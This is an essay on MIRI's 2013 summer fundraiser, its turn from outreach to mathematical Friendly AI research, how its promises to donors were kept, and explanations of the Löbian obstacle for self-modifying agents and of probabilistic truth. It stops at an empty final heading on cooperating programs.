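# MIRI's 2013 summer fundraiser and its turn to mathematical research

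## What the 2013 appeal promised, and why MIRI turned to mathematics

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. In July and August 2013 it ran a fundraiser, the 2013 Summer Matching Challenge, which raised $400,000, more than any of its earlier fundraisers. MIRI wanted the money for short workshops, which it had only just begun to run, where mathematicians would develop the theory of a safe, self-improving AI. MIRI's promises to its donors can be checked against the record, but it is harder to judge whether the mathematics helped to make AI safe, since a charity can keep every promise and still have picked the wrong work.

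MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. *Why MIRI?* (MIRI, 2014), a short profile, gives the premise behind its founding: creating smarter-than-human AI that is good for the world might be an unusually efficient way to do good. People not yet born vastly outnumber people now alive, so on this view humanity's path over the very long run matters most. MIRI called the AI it hoped for "Friendly AI", which in 2013 it defined as an AI that has humane values and can improve itself stably. Its builders would have to give it the right values, and it would have to keep them each time it rewrote itself.

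### From three activities to one

Until late 2012 the institute did research, ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and taught people to reason and decide better. Within a few months it gave up the conference and the teaching.

Singularity University (2012), which trains business and government leaders in fast-moving technologies, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit conference, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain. The institute therefore needed a new name, which *We Are Now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (MIRI, 2013) announced on 30 January. The institute wanted to avoid confusion with the buyer. It also now wanted researchers, and researchers had told it that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name. The teaching went to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied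 Rationality (CFAR), which ran five workshops in 2012.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) used the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It argued that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters and potential researchers. Most of the proceeds from selling the Summit went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", which the institute at this point planned to hire. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, said in the press release about the sale that the institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the appeal that opened the same day, included among its plans for "the coming months" trying hard to recruit enough mathematical talent to launch the team.

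For that winter drive, eight donors offered to match gifts up to $115,000 by 5 January. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), the drive met its goal and raised $230,000 with the match, but it ran past the original deadline, until 20 January.

The institute had also tried a cheaper way of doing research. In November 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher and the originator of the idea of Friendly AI, spent a week in Berkeley working on a single problem with Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The main aim was to learn how large such a team should be and whether it could make any progress on the problem. The group produced a new probabilistic logic, worth one to three papers by their own estimate, and this impressed MIRI enough to change its plan.

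### The argument of April 2013

In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published in April, MIRI (2013) explained its decisions to put less effort into public outreach and to move its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had reached both decisions after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders.

MIRI chose not to focus on outreach because it was unsure that more of it would achieve much, and because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had begun to do it with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

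The case for mathematics took longer to make and worked by elimination. MIRI sorted its past work into three kinds. Expository research is writing up clearly what insiders already know. Strategic research is trying to foresee how technologies will develop and which actions available today would help. Friendly AI research is about the design of the machine itself.

MIRI thought its expository writing had been useful, mainly to people who had just discovered its website. But a long survey of proposals for handling AI risk was nearly ready, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing a book on machine superintelligence, so MIRI saw little value in funding more. It rated good strategic research highly and kept one staff member, Carl Shulman, on it for nearly all of 2013. But very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers could not easily catch up because the insiders had never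 clearly written down most of their analysis. MIRI also believed that it had an edge in Friendly AI research, where Yudkowsky had done more technical work than anyone else.

MIRI also divided Friendly AI research into philosophy problems and mathematics problems. A philosophy problem is one that nobody yet knows how to state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values (roughly, to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer). A mathematics problem has an exact statement, and MIRI's example was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty that an agent reasoning by proof cannot in general trust a successor that uses the same proof system. MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would in time become mathematics problems. It cited as precedents the formalization of information by Claude Shannon in 1948, of complexity by Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965, and of rational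 choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947. These are impressive cases, but because all of them are successes, they don't show how many philosophical questions have resisted the same treatment.

MIRI gave much the same two reasons for starting with mathematics rather than philosophy or strategy: money could buy it more easily, and academics would take it up more readily. Readers of a strategic argument about AI must first grant several contested assumptions, for instance about when advanced AI will arrive or whether a machine could be very intelligent whatever its goal. A crisp mathematics problem requires no such assumptions, so anyone with the right training can understand it quickly and may want to solve it without caring about AI risk.

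MIRI's evidence for the second reason was an incident from that spring. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of the result from the November workshop, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had read and commented on it. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* on the website LessWrong, a reader wrote that interest from Gowers and the mathematical physicist John Baez had made the reader much more confident in MIRI's mission than a few days before, though that confidence was "still pretty low". The incident shows that a first-rate mathematician could see at once what the draft was about, which MIRI could seldom have said of its strategic work. But a comment takes an hour at most, so it is weak evidence that such people would spend weeks on the subject. The twelve participants in the second workshop, then in progress, were better evidence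 of that.

Both reasons concern what a small charity could get for its money and who might join in, not which problem most needs solving. Muehlhauser gave fuller reasons in October 2013, after the fundraiser, when he and Yudkowsky met Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky argued bluntly that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect it to start, so MIRI should find people who could map out all the theoretical problems, pay them, and get on with it. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make the technical progress, but said his own reasons were more varied. He said technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and those people might then think about strategy too. He also expected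 some strategic facts to emerge only from trying to build a Friendly AI, such as how close designs for one are to designs for an AI worse than one merely indifferent to people.

How one judges the outcome depends on whose account one uses. Muehlhauser's account implies that the programme could be worthwhile for the recruits, academic standing and strategic insight it brought, even if the central problems stayed open. Yudkowsky treated those benefits as means to the goal of solving the problems.

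### Workshops before salaries

By April MIRI was less sure of its December hiring plan, and wrote that it might or might not hire new mathematical researchers. A shortage of funds was part of the reason, but MIRI gave more weight to a method it had borrowed from business. MIRI's *The Lean Nonprofit* (2013) adapts the advice of the entrepreneur Eric Ries to charities. Ries advises a new venture to release the crudest workable version of its product at once, find out by experiment what its customers want, and change course when the results demand it. A standard example is the founder of the shoe retailer Zappos. Before he had any inventory, he photographed shoes in local shops and put the pictures online to see whether anyone would buy shoes that way.

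For research, this favoured workshops over salaried positions. A salary commits a charity to one person for years, while a workshop lasts about a week and the next one can change the participants, size and format. MIRI expected its further workshops of 2013 to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. It also planned to host visiting fellows, and Yudkowsky was to write up open problems (unsolved questions stated clearly enough for outsiders to work on) to give mathematicians a starting point.

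The analogy has a gap, which the essay partly concedes. A shoe shop can tell from its sales whether it is right, but a charity has no such signal and can grow a lot while losing sight of its mission. The essay proposes keeping the mission fixed and testing only the strategies and products that serve it. But the quickest signals available to a workshop on Friendly AI were papers, participants' estimates and mathematicians' interest, all of which can look good while the work does nothing for safety.

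### The appeal and its nine promises

MIRI (2013) opened the summer challenge on its blog on 8 July. Until 15 August, four donors would match everyone else's donations dollar for dollar, up to $200,000. They were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev, who had also helped fund the winter match.

MIRI based its case for donations first on its work since January. It had a new name and website, it had held its second research workshop, and a third was under way. It had published an ebook, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, six analyses on its blog, and guides such as a list of recommended courses for would-be researchers. The main evidence was six new papers. Four were technical, one each on truth in probabilistic logic, agents that modify themselves, cooperation between programs, and the comparison of decision algorithms. The other two were a strategic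 study of the economics of an intelligence explosion and the survey of responses to AI risk. This was a respectable amount of work for half a year, although some of it was research of the kinds that MIRI was now scaling back.

About two weeks later MIRI (2013) posted a fuller version on LessWrong, the discussion site that it maintained, under the title *MIRI's 2013 Summer Matching Challenge*. A reader asked why the site's users had heard so late. The delay was partly an experiment, came the reply, to see whether donors followed the blog, the newsletter or LessWrong. MIRI had also hoped to link to an interview explaining what happens at a workshop, and had given up waiting for it. The later version gave more detail and contained three plans that were missing from the blog. Put together, the two texts commit MIRI to the following:

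1. Hold "many more" research workshops, including one in September and one in December 2013, with Baez attending in December. The LessWrong version places both in Berkeley.
2. Hold a workshop in Oxford, on dates yet to be fixed (LessWrong only).
3. Continue Yudkowsky's series on open problems in Friendly AI, which had reached its second instalment.
4. Continue to publish strategic analyses, mostly on the blog.
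5. Continue to publish interviews with experts, of which three had appeared (LessWrong only).
6. Publish edited ebooks of *The Sequences, 2006–2009*, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, and of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI Foom Debate*, his argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might overtake people.
7. Continue to set up the infrastructure for a Friendly AI research team, such as new offices and endowments for researchers.
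8. Recruit, "over several years", enough top-level mathematical talent to launch that team.
9. Hire an experienced development director, meaning a professional fundraiser (LessWrong only, and worded as a hope).

Only the September and December workshops had dates, so donors could check those by the end of the year. They could also count the ebooks whenever they came out. But the promises to "continue" specified no quantity, so one more post would technically have met them. By the time of the LessWrong post, MIRI had already moved to offices two blocks from the University of California, Berkeley. It listed the move as an accomplishment but still included new offices among its plans.

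MIRI had already promised both ebooks, the series on open problems and the research team in December 2012. It had listed the team among its plans for the coming months, but now described it as a task for several years. This change fits the April decision to run workshops first. It also meant that donors would have to wait longest to judge the most ambitious item on the list.

The nine items committed MIRI to holding meetings, publishing texts and looking for people, not to any research result. MIRI did not say which problem it expected to solve or what would count as failure. That was honest for research of this kind, but completing all nine items would not show whether the research had worked. One LessWrong commenter came close to this point by dividing the task into giving an AI humane values and making it keep them. The commenter observed that nearly all the current work concerned keeping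 them, and that progress there would be no help if giving an AI such values proved intractable. The reply was that the next open problem in Yudkowsky's queue was about giving an AI those values.

The appeal also did not include a budget. $400,000 would pay for eighty workshops at $5,000 each, so most of the money was evidently meant for other things, including salaries and offices. Donors who wanted to know how their money would be used could book a call with Louie Helm, the deputy director. In the newsletter that carried the same appeal, MIRI (2013) advertised for someone to write grant applications, an early sign, like its hope of hiring a development director, that it did not want to depend on such drives forever.

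### Borrowing to catch the match

Gifts announced in the LessWrong thread ranged from a student's $10 to $5,000. The longest argument there began with a supporter who gave $1,000 a month and had continued through a 20% pay cut. Another commenter advised such donors to take out a bank loan, donate it all at once so that the match would double it, and repay the bank with the money they would have given each month. The commenter reasoned that someone truly committed to giving $1,000 a month for years is in the same position as someone repaying a loan.

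Others called this bad policy because matching drives happened about every six months and each had a cap. The commenter then concluded that monthly donors should stop, save up, and give everything at the next drive. Someone recalled, but could not find the source, that MIRI preferred monthly gifts because it could plan around them. This raised the question of why MIRI rewarded people for giving twice a year, and someone guessed that it was probably to attract those who did not give monthly. The proposals escalated to taking out a collective loan and emptying one's savings account, and another reader asked about selling kidneys.

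The case for the loan holds only if the four matching donors would have kept their money had others not given, and MIRI did not tell readers what would happen to any unmatched part of the $200,000. If the four would have given it anyway, a dollar donated in October was worth as much to MIRI as one donated in July, and donors had no reason to borrow. The cap weakens the case further, because once small donors had filled it, a borrowed dollar would not have been matched. MIRI had in any case removed the practical problem by letting anyone who pledged to give monthly for at least six months have six months' worth counted and matched immediately.

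The drive narrowly met its goal. According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), MIRI announced on Facebook at 8:45 p.m. Pacific time on 15 August that it was $555 short, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount. The $400,000 total came from "dozens of donors", but four people gave half of it as the match. Because of the six-month rule, some of the rest had been pledged but not yet paid.

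## What MIRI delivered, promise by promise

MIRI held the September and December workshops on time, and held the Oxford workshop between them. It kept most of its other promises, though some of them late. It had also hoped for a development director, but got the nearest equivalent only in 2016. Most of the evidence comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who assessed the year in MIRI's blog series *2013 in Review* and later wrote a shorter review of 2014.

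| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Many more workshops, including September and December | MIRI held both, but only one workshop in all of 2014 |
| 2. A workshop in Oxford | Took place in November 2013 |
| 3. Yudkowsky's series on open problems | One new problem by the end of 2013, with others doing much of the writing |
| 4. Strategic analyses | Nine more by December 2013, fifteen in 2014 |
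| 5. Expert interviews | 16 in the second half of 2013, 54 in 2014 |
| 6. Two ebooks | The *AI-Foom Debate* came out in 2013, *The Sequences* in March 2015 |
| 7. Infrastructure for a research team | New offices and easier visas, but no sign of endowments for researchers |
| 8. Recruiting the team, over several years | From one full-time researcher at the end of 2013 to four in March 2015 |
| 9. A development director (a hope) | Post still vacant in mid-2014; MIRI hired a "Communications and Development Strategist" in 2016 |

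### The workshops

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. In April, before the fundraiser, it tried as many open problems with as many people as it could gather, to find out which problems were tractable and who was good at them. The later workshops were shorter and focused on one or two subjects.

| 2013 | Place and length | Participants | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April | Berkeley, three weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | Progress on truth in probabilistic logic, cooperation between programs, and the Löbian obstacle |
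| July | Berkeley, one week | 8 | One main result, which Abram Demski described in a blog post |
| 7–13 September | Berkeley, one week | 11 | New toy problems in decision theory and some progress on formalizing one such theory |
| 23–29 November | Oxford, one week | 11 | Groundwork for December |
| 14–20 December | Berkeley, one week | 13 | Seven short technical reports |

In its April strategy, MIRI expected four to eight people at each later workshop, but all except July's had more than eight. Muehlhauser thought the July workshop made less progress per day than April's. The December workshop looks like the most fruitful, but MIRI had also changed how it wrote up results. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so this time the participants wrote theirs up during the meeting and in the days after it. Some of the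 seven reports also drew on work done at Oxford.

Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems it would address. Benja Fallenstein, who modelled human and animal behaviour at Bristol University and had attended two workshops, described the work that followed in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. MIRI had delayed its LessWrong appeal to wait for the interview, which came out on 4 August, with eleven days of the drive left. Fallenstein said that nobody could directly tackle the question of how an AI keeps its goals through billions of rewrites, so the participants worked on a much smaller problem, the Löbian obstacle. They imagined a program that acts only when it can prove that the outcome will be good, and looked for designs that would let it trust a successor that followed the same rule.

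Muehlhauser asked whether any practical AI would work by proof. Fallenstein did not expect one to prove literally that its actions were good, and hoped instead for "insights that lead to insights". Muehlhauser then raised an objection from Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, whose first choice would have been a martingale, a tool from probability theory that can limit the total risk of failure over a very long run of uncertain steps. Fallenstein agreed that this allowed slightly larger risks at some steps, but said that most steps would still have to be extremely safe. Experiments could not establish that, since nobody can simulate how an AI will behave once it is far more powerful than its builders, so formal proof was the remaining option. Fallenstein admitted that the work was risky and might be a dead end, but saw a reason to start anyway, because researchers who waited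 until they knew how advanced AI would work might not have enough time left.

### Who came, and what they did afterwards

Thirty-five researchers attended at least one of the five workshops, and seven more people came only for the first day of one. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, and three held a faculty post of assistant professor or above. The Oxford meeting drew most heavily on academia. Nine of the eleven people MIRI listed as confirmed came from universities or research institutes, including Cambridge, Leeds, Freiburg and Munich. But nearly all the year's participants were under 30 and had published little. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review.

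MIRI opened an application form in June and had received 227 serious applications by the end of the year. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, with 47 applications still to process, and 23 of the 60 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of those 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before. These newcomers, roughly a dozen people, made up about a third of all participants, and each spent a week or more on the problems. Their attendance is much better support for MIRI's belief that mathematics would attract outsiders than a few comments from famous mathematicians. The newcomers' median rating of how happy they were to have come was 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

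Fewer of them went on to do their own Friendly AI research than Muehlhauser had hoped. One reason he gave was that the leading researchers he approached most often complained that MIRI's writing was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to make. Another was that people who approached the problems simply as mathematics could spend all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and produce nothing useful to it. By far the largest contributions came from people who had Friendly AI in mind. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), Muehlhauser added that newcomers found it hard to contribute at workshops without better tutorials and more time to think.

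These lessons weaken the April 2013 argument that a clearly defined problem would let anyone with the right training join in without caring about AI risk. Muehlhauser still held to it. He could find earlier related work in ordinary academic fields for every open problem that Yudkowsky had described, and he took this as a sign that academics would accept the subject if MIRI presented it properly. But MIRI changed its methods. It held its only workshop of 2014 in May, mostly or entirely for people who already knew the research, and it began to fund MIRIx, a programme of local groups that organise their own meetings. By the time of MIRI's review of 2014, there were 14 such groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting. Donors who had counted on "many more" workshops got three in the rest of 2013 after the drive closed in August, and one in 2014. MIRI changed its plan for stated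 reasons, as *The Lean Nonprofit* recommends.

### From the comment thread to the director's office

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. In March 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein, who had by then attended four workshops, and Nate Soares, who had attended one. Both started in April. Patrick LaVictoire, whose approach to cooperation between programs had been one of the successes of April 2013, joined in March 2015 as the fourth full-time researcher. Muehlhauser had wanted the research programme to grow faster in 2014, and blamed the shortfall mostly on having too few staff to start new recruitment projects.

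In the comments on MIRI's LessWrong appeal, Soares, posting as So8res, wrote that he had donated and that his employer, Google, would match the donation. He later gave again, remarking that MIRI was "more underfunded than I thought". He also worked through several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses, and Muehlhauser wrote that without this study Soares could not have attended a workshop that year. He attended the December workshop while still at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. In *Taking the reins at MIRI*, Soares says he wrote a dozen papers in his first year or so, half of them as the main author.

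In May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell. The board unanimously chose Soares to succeed him. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) praised Soares's technical ability and how quickly he learned new skills. Soares took over on 1 June, less than two years after his first comment in the fundraiser thread.

His promotion left the team with one fewer researcher, but MIRI soon made up the loss. Jessica Taylor was due to start in August 2015, and MIRI welcomed Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of CFAR, as its fifth research fellow in its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász were due to follow later that year. Bárász had been one of the four people at the original workshop of November 2012.

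As a way to hire staff, the workshops did what MIRI wanted. They let it see people at work before offering them a salary, and all three researchers it added by March 2015 had attended at least one. But none of the three was an outsider won over by a mathematics problem. Soares was a donor before he was a participant, Fallenstein was another commenter in the same thread, and LaVictoire completed the next drive with a donation that MIRI (2013) said came from his "altruism tip jar". It is also hard to tell from their credentials whether they were the "top-level" mathematical talent mentioned in the appeal. In August 2013 Fallenstein's degree was a bachelor's in mathematics, and Soares had only just taught himself much of what he needed.

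### The smaller promises

The series on open problems continued, but slowly. Yudkowsky's paper on agents that modify themselves had taken about two months of research time, so MIRI tried a less time-consuming method. Yudkowsky set out his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger, a part-time employee, worked with others to turn them into clearer posts for LessWrong. The first post, in December 2013, was about naturalized induction, or how a program that learns about the world can treat itself and its own observations as physical parts of that world. MIRI had told a LessWrong commenter to expect the next problem to be how to give an AI humane values, but none of the four technical open problems that Muehlhauser listed for 2013 was about that. The closest work that year was a short philosophical paper he wrote with a colleague.

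MIRI published more interviews than it had promised, with 16 between July and December 2013. Muehlhauser considered them a good use of time because each took staff a few hours, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis. MIRI published 54 more in 2014, although it decided halfway through that year that further interviews were becoming less valuable. It also continued its analyses, producing nine in-depth and fourteen short ones over the whole of 2013. In MIRI's review of this work, Muehlhauser acknowledged that such research could settle little. He wrote that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of effort to shift the odds on one important strategic question by a factor of two.

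Of the two ebooks, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) was ready before the winter appeal. MIRI was still editing *The Sequences* in the summer of 2014, according to that year's appeal (MIRI 2014), and published it in March 2015, about 20 months after the July 2013 appeal.

As for infrastructure, MIRI already had its new offices when the drive began. In 2013 it won an exemption from the annual limit on American H-1B work visas, which made it easier to hire from abroad. Muehlhauser mentions no endowment for researchers in his posts on operations, research and fundraising in 2013 or in his review of 2014.

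MIRI was still looking for a full-time director of development in June 2014. Early in 2015 Muehlhauser still wanted more fundraising staff, partly to free his own time for the research programme. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that it had hired Colm Ó Riain as Communications and Development Strategist. He was evidently doing much of the job that MIRI had described in 2013, since MIRI (2018) later wrote of his donor relationships and "fundraising focus". Before hiring him, MIRI raised $629,123 from 258 donors in its summer 2015 drive, well above the record set in 2013.

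### How much research, and how MIRI could tell

Muehlhauser claimed that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012. He called this a subjective impression, and the list of publications partly supports it. For the earlier period, he could name a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. For 2013, he had five papers and the seven reports from December.

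That increase counts only public work, however. Muehlhauser said that if one counted unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had done far more before 2013 than MIRI and all its workshops did that year. Part of the increase therefore came from writing down what insiders already knew, which is useful but is not the same as discovering it. MIRI had already listed the four main technical papers of 2013 among its accomplishments when it asked for money in July. Between the end of the drive and the end of the year, the workshops mostly produced the seven December reports, which Muehlhauser later described as "uncommonly short".

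In the post on operations in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he also admitted that he had found no numbers that tracked what MIRI cared about, so it had no good way to measure its progress. Improvements to payroll, databases and other office systems had taken up too much of his time, and he had never set himself a deadline for working out what to measure. This was a serious gap, because MIRI had chosen workshops in order to learn quickly from experiments.

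Reviews of this kind are still good evidence of whether MIRI held a workshop, hired a researcher or published a book. Anyone could check these facts, so Muehlhauser had little to gain by misreporting them. His admissions of disappointment also deserve some trust, because he was writing partly for donors. His judgements of success are less reliable. In the June 2014 plan he wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and that its progress had shown the technical agenda to be "highly tractable". His evidence was that the researchers had made progress on many fronts and did not feel close to running out of ideas. This gave MIRI a reason to continue, but it was a weak test of the new focus because the programme was unlikely to fail it.

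### What the money caused

MIRI may have been able to keep its promise of workshops without the fundraiser. MIRI (2013) announced the September workshop, with dates and a list of participants, on the day the drive opened, so that meeting would almost certainly have gone ahead anyway. The workshops were also cheap. Even at several times the $5,000 each MIRI had estimated in April, the three that followed the drive would have used only a small part of the $400,000.

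The money could have made more difference to salaries, but the summer drive was not MIRI's only source of funds. The fundraising post in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) gives the income from March 2013 to February 2014:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, and employers matching their gifts | $690,000 |
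| Donations in kind | $89,000 |
| Small schemes such as a charity credit card | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

This comes to about $1.66 million, roughly a quarter of it from the summer drive. The largest gift came from McCaleb, a new donor. Muehlhauser wrote that it let the research programme "jump forward more quickly" than he had planned, but he did not say this about the summer drive.

Without the drive, MIRI would still have taken in about $1.26 million, close to the $1,237,557 it raised in 2014, when it employed three researchers for most of the year. It might therefore have hired Fallenstein and Soares anyway. The comparison is rough, because XRP was volatile and MIRI had sold only about a quarter of its holding by late March 2014, for about $227,000. Thiel's money matched donations to the following winter's drive, so MIRI could not have relied on it in August. The summer donors most plausibly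 gave MIRI a steadier income and more confidence to plan, benefits that a list of results would not show.

Muehlhauser also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they had donated. About 35 people replied. Nearly all said they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half also said they were excited about the technical research and its results. This suggests that the turn to mathematics helped to raise money, though people tend to speak well of a charity they have just supported, and Muehlhauser did not survey anyone who had stopped giving. Twenty-one said they had first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Most of these donors had therefore found MIRI through popular writing, while MIRI was moving its own effort away from outreach.

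## What the mathematics proved

MIRI had already released the first three results explained below when the summer fundraiser began, so its donors did not fund them. The best-known version of the paper on cooperation between programs is dated January 2014, but the work goes back to the April 2013 workshop.

All three papers prove theorems about idealised reasoners, most of which have unlimited time to look for proofs. A theorem can establish whether such a reasoner could do a certain thing, but not whether any real AI resembles the reasoner closely enough for the result to matter.

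### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Since one can encode any proof as a number, PA can express statements about its own proofs. For any statement φ, logicians write □φ for "there is a proof of φ".

Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true"), then PA also proves φ. PA therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ if it is consistent. When φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

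The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, "If this sentence is provable, then φ." Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and assume within PA that ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then φ" is provable, because that is what ψ means. "ψ is provable" is also provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together these make φ provable, and so, by the supposition, true. PA has now proved "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is ψ itself, so ψ is provable and φ follows.

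In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI", Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to an AI that builds its own successor. An agent "tiles" when it approves the construction of agents much like itself, and those agents do the same in turn. The question, as LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* puts it, is how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep goals like its own. The simplest design fails, for the following reasons:

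1. The agent takes an action only if its formal system, T, proves that the action achieves its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that uses T and follows the same rule. The successor will be cleverer, so the agent cannot list its future actions and check each one. It needs a general argument that they will all be good.
3. The agent does know that if the successor takes an action, T proves that the action achieves the goal.
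4. To conclude that the action really will achieve the goal, the agent must prove in T that "if T proves this action achieves the goal, then it does", and must do so for every action open to the successor.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves to be good. The agent is back to checking the actions one by one.

The Löbian obstacle is that the agent cannot conclude by its own rule that the successor is safe, even if an outsider who trusts T can see that it is.

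One way around the problem is to give the successor a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An agent that uses PA+5 can trust a successor that uses PA+4, at least for claims of the form "this will never happen". But each successor must use a system one level weaker, so the agent at the bottom cannot build a successor it trusts.

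The paper also described an "infinite waterfall", an endless series of systems in which each can prove the next one consistent. A report from the December 2013 workshop constructed such a series. The levels never run out, but every successor still lacks its builder's proof that the successor's system is consistent. Benja Fallenstein's approach, parametric polymorphism, replaced the number of remaining levels with a symbol for an unspecified number. Each agent shows that its successor is safe with one level fewer, and because the argument works for any number, every generation can use the same system. Another December report found that mathematical strength still fell in one formalization of this idea.

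An agent can also trust its successors too much. If it must press a button at some point and can always prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can pass the job on every day, and nobody ever presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox, the subject of a third December report. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the puzzle as only partly solved and left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its successors.

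*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which derives limits on AI self-improvement from the theory of computation, still cites the obstacle as a related difficulty for agents that must verify more capable successors. The theorem covers only agents that insist on proof, and only where the successor's way of checking its actions is itself in question. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for work on tiling agents, preferred to assume that the learning algorithm has a fixed "meta level" while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. That might make useful properties easier to prove, but the commenter still thought the obstacle was important for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence.

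### Truth, to within any margin of error

In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent language strong enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. The more popular is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a second, richer language. For an agent reasoning about itself, that brings back the ladder of ever stronger systems. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The draft's objection is that the language then has no way to test which sentences these are, and that many ordinary properties become undefined along with the paradoxes.

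Paul Christiano proposed replacing truth with probability. "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", the paper from the November 2012 workshop, gives a language a symbol for the probabilities that the system itself assigns to sentences. The liar sentence then has a counterpart, G: "The system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5."

If a system assigns probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities and 0 to every false one, it can't consistently assign any probability to G. If it gives G less than 0.5, then G is true, so the system must give it 1. If it gives G 0.5 or more, then G is false, so the system must give it 0.

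The paper weakens the requirement slightly. Whenever the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the system must assign a probability of 1 to the statement that it does. G can now have a probability of exactly 0.5. The system assigns a probability of 1 to this value's being between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 0.5, but not to its being exactly 0.5. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the value's being slightly below 0.5, which is what G means, so the contradiction disappears. The change makes little difference in practice, since programmers rarely rely on two decimal numbers in a computer being exactly equal.

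The paper uses a fixed-point theorem to show that one assignment can meet this requirement for all sentences at once. It pairs each candidate assignment of probabilities with the set of all assignments that describe the candidate correctly. The theorem guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own set, which means that it describes itself correctly. But the proof gives no method for computing such an assignment. The workshop's participants also had not shown how a self-modifying agent would use the logic to trust its successor, which had been the purpose of the search.

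Later work found further limits. According to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, if an assignment meets the requirement and obeys the ordinary laws of probability, it gives all its weight to "non-standard" versions of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. The example of G suggests why. If G's probability is below 0.5 by less than any ordinary fraction, the gap must be infinitely small, and ordinary arithmetic has no such quantity.

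A second limit concerns trust more directly. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that such a system must give probability zero to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy a version of the self-knowledge requirement. The system can have both properties but cannot believe that it does, which is uncomfortably close to the original problem. In *How to express self-referential probability*, the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore instead extended the idea of sentences that are neither true nor false, so that some self-referential sentences receive a range of probabilities rather than a single value.

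### Programs that cooperate because they can prove it

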